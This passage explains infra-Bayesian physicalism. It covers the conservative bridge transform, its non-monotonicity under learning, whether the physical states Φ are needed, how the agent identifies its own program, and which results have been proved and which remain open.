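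Ogren's post, for which Kosoy supplied the mathematics, removes the principle by changing the transform. The *conservative* bridge transform starts from the contributions in Br(Θ) whose sets α are as large as possible, and adds back only what it needs to form a consistent hypothesis. Roughly, a program now runs only if the hypothesis gives a reason why it must. When a coin controls the lamp, α is {0, 1} and the program isn't running. The agent can also switch off S, because under this transform paying has a loss of 1 and not paying has a loss of 100. The revision keeps worst-case planning, so if the critic's argument is valid, at least one of the argument's other assumptions must fail here.

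Under the conservative transform, learning more can create new possibilities, when it should only rule them out. Suppose there is only one physical state, and one program with two possible outputs. An agent that knows nothing about the output concludes that the program isn't running. If it then learns that the output is 1, it concludes that the program is running. The original transform avoids this reversal because it never rules out that the program is running.

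Kosoy thinks the old principle is still partly true of learning, in that an agent can learn that a program is running but can't learn with confidence that one isn't.

### Do the physical states do any work?

The loss function depends on y and α but not on the physical state x. Kosoy chose this deliberately, because an agent that cared about physical things directly would need another bridge, from quarks to whatever it valued. An agent that wants paperclips must instead want the world to run a computation that simulates a physics with paperclips in it, so it values a simulated paperclip as much as a steel one. The agent also can't prefer a quantum world that simulates a classical one to a classical world that simulates a quantum one. Kosoy grants that some people will object to this, but thinks others may find it liberating.

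One reader of the 2021 work asked what Φ adds if the calculation discards it before comparing policies, and why the agent should not begin with a prior over Γ alone. Kosoy answered that a prior over Γ would not be enough, because the losses and the policies depend on which programs run as well as on what they return. An agent could begin with beliefs about y and α directly, but the choice of prior matters, and the right one arguably comes from applying the bridge transform to a prior that favors simple physical theories. On reflection, she thought that the two approaches might be nearly equivalent, and that the theory could perhaps do without Φ but not without the bridge transform.

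*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* goes further by defining a hypothesis as a belief about y and α and treating the details of Φ as minimally important. Every such hypothesis comes from some choice of Φ and Θ through the conservative transform, so dropping Φ excludes nothing.

The concession weakens the claim that the theory derives the bridge, because a belief about y and α already includes a belief about which programs run. The theory still imposes a consistency requirement, since an agent can't be sure that 7 × 9 is 63 unless something in the world computes it. But this requirement is far from enough to find the agent in a bare physical description.

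Even with Φ in place, the connection between the lamp and the program was part of Θ from the start. Filan asked whether someone has to specify which physical situations go with which programs. Kosoy replied that the prior should allow every possible connection and let experience narrow them down. Experience with a single program may not be enough, though, because if the program in fact returns 0, a lamp that tracks it looks exactly like a lamp that is always off. The agent would have to watch the same machine run other programs, and then rely on its preference for simple hypotheses to conclude that the lamp follows whatever the machine computes.

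The agent also has to be told that it is G. The transform can find G wherever it runs, but it doesn't show that the agent is G and not some larger program that contains G, such as all the software in a robot. So Hanson's objection that an agent could take the laws of physics to be its program still applies. People don't know their source code. Kosoy suggests that they can still use the theory by following a procedure that refers to its own code, in effect running a physicalist agent inside themselves. G is then definite only because the person chose it.

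### What has been proved

Most of the proved results concern the transform, but Kosoy and Appel also showed that in worlds with no predictors and a clear boundary between agent and environment, a selfish physicalist agent evaluates policies exactly as an ordinary infra-Bayesian agent does. Their evaluations can differ if a predictor simulates the agent, because the physicalist counts the simulation's experiences as its own. A selfish physicalist may therefore care about what happens to it inside the predictor's computer, whereas Neal's argument for one-boxing requires the simulation to care about the real participant's money.

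Much less work exists on how such an agent would learn. Kosoy told Filan in 2022 that she and Appel had not proved any bounds on its losses, though she expected simple ones to hold. For example, if an experiment would reveal which world is actual without adding to the agent's losses, the agent should do as well as if it had known from the beginning. Ogren's post describes the lack of a learning theory as the biggest remaining gap. Kosoy has since sketched a definition of learning in which the agent first runs thought experiments on a trusted simulator and then writes a program to act in the world. The definition ignores the physical side effects of those experiments, and she has not shown that any practical algorithm satisfies it.

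Kosoy has also applied the theory to quantum mechanics and renamed it "formal computational realism". Apart from this and the conservative transform, little seems to have changed by 2026, and nobody appears to have proved that a physicalist agent would learn which physical events depend on its code.
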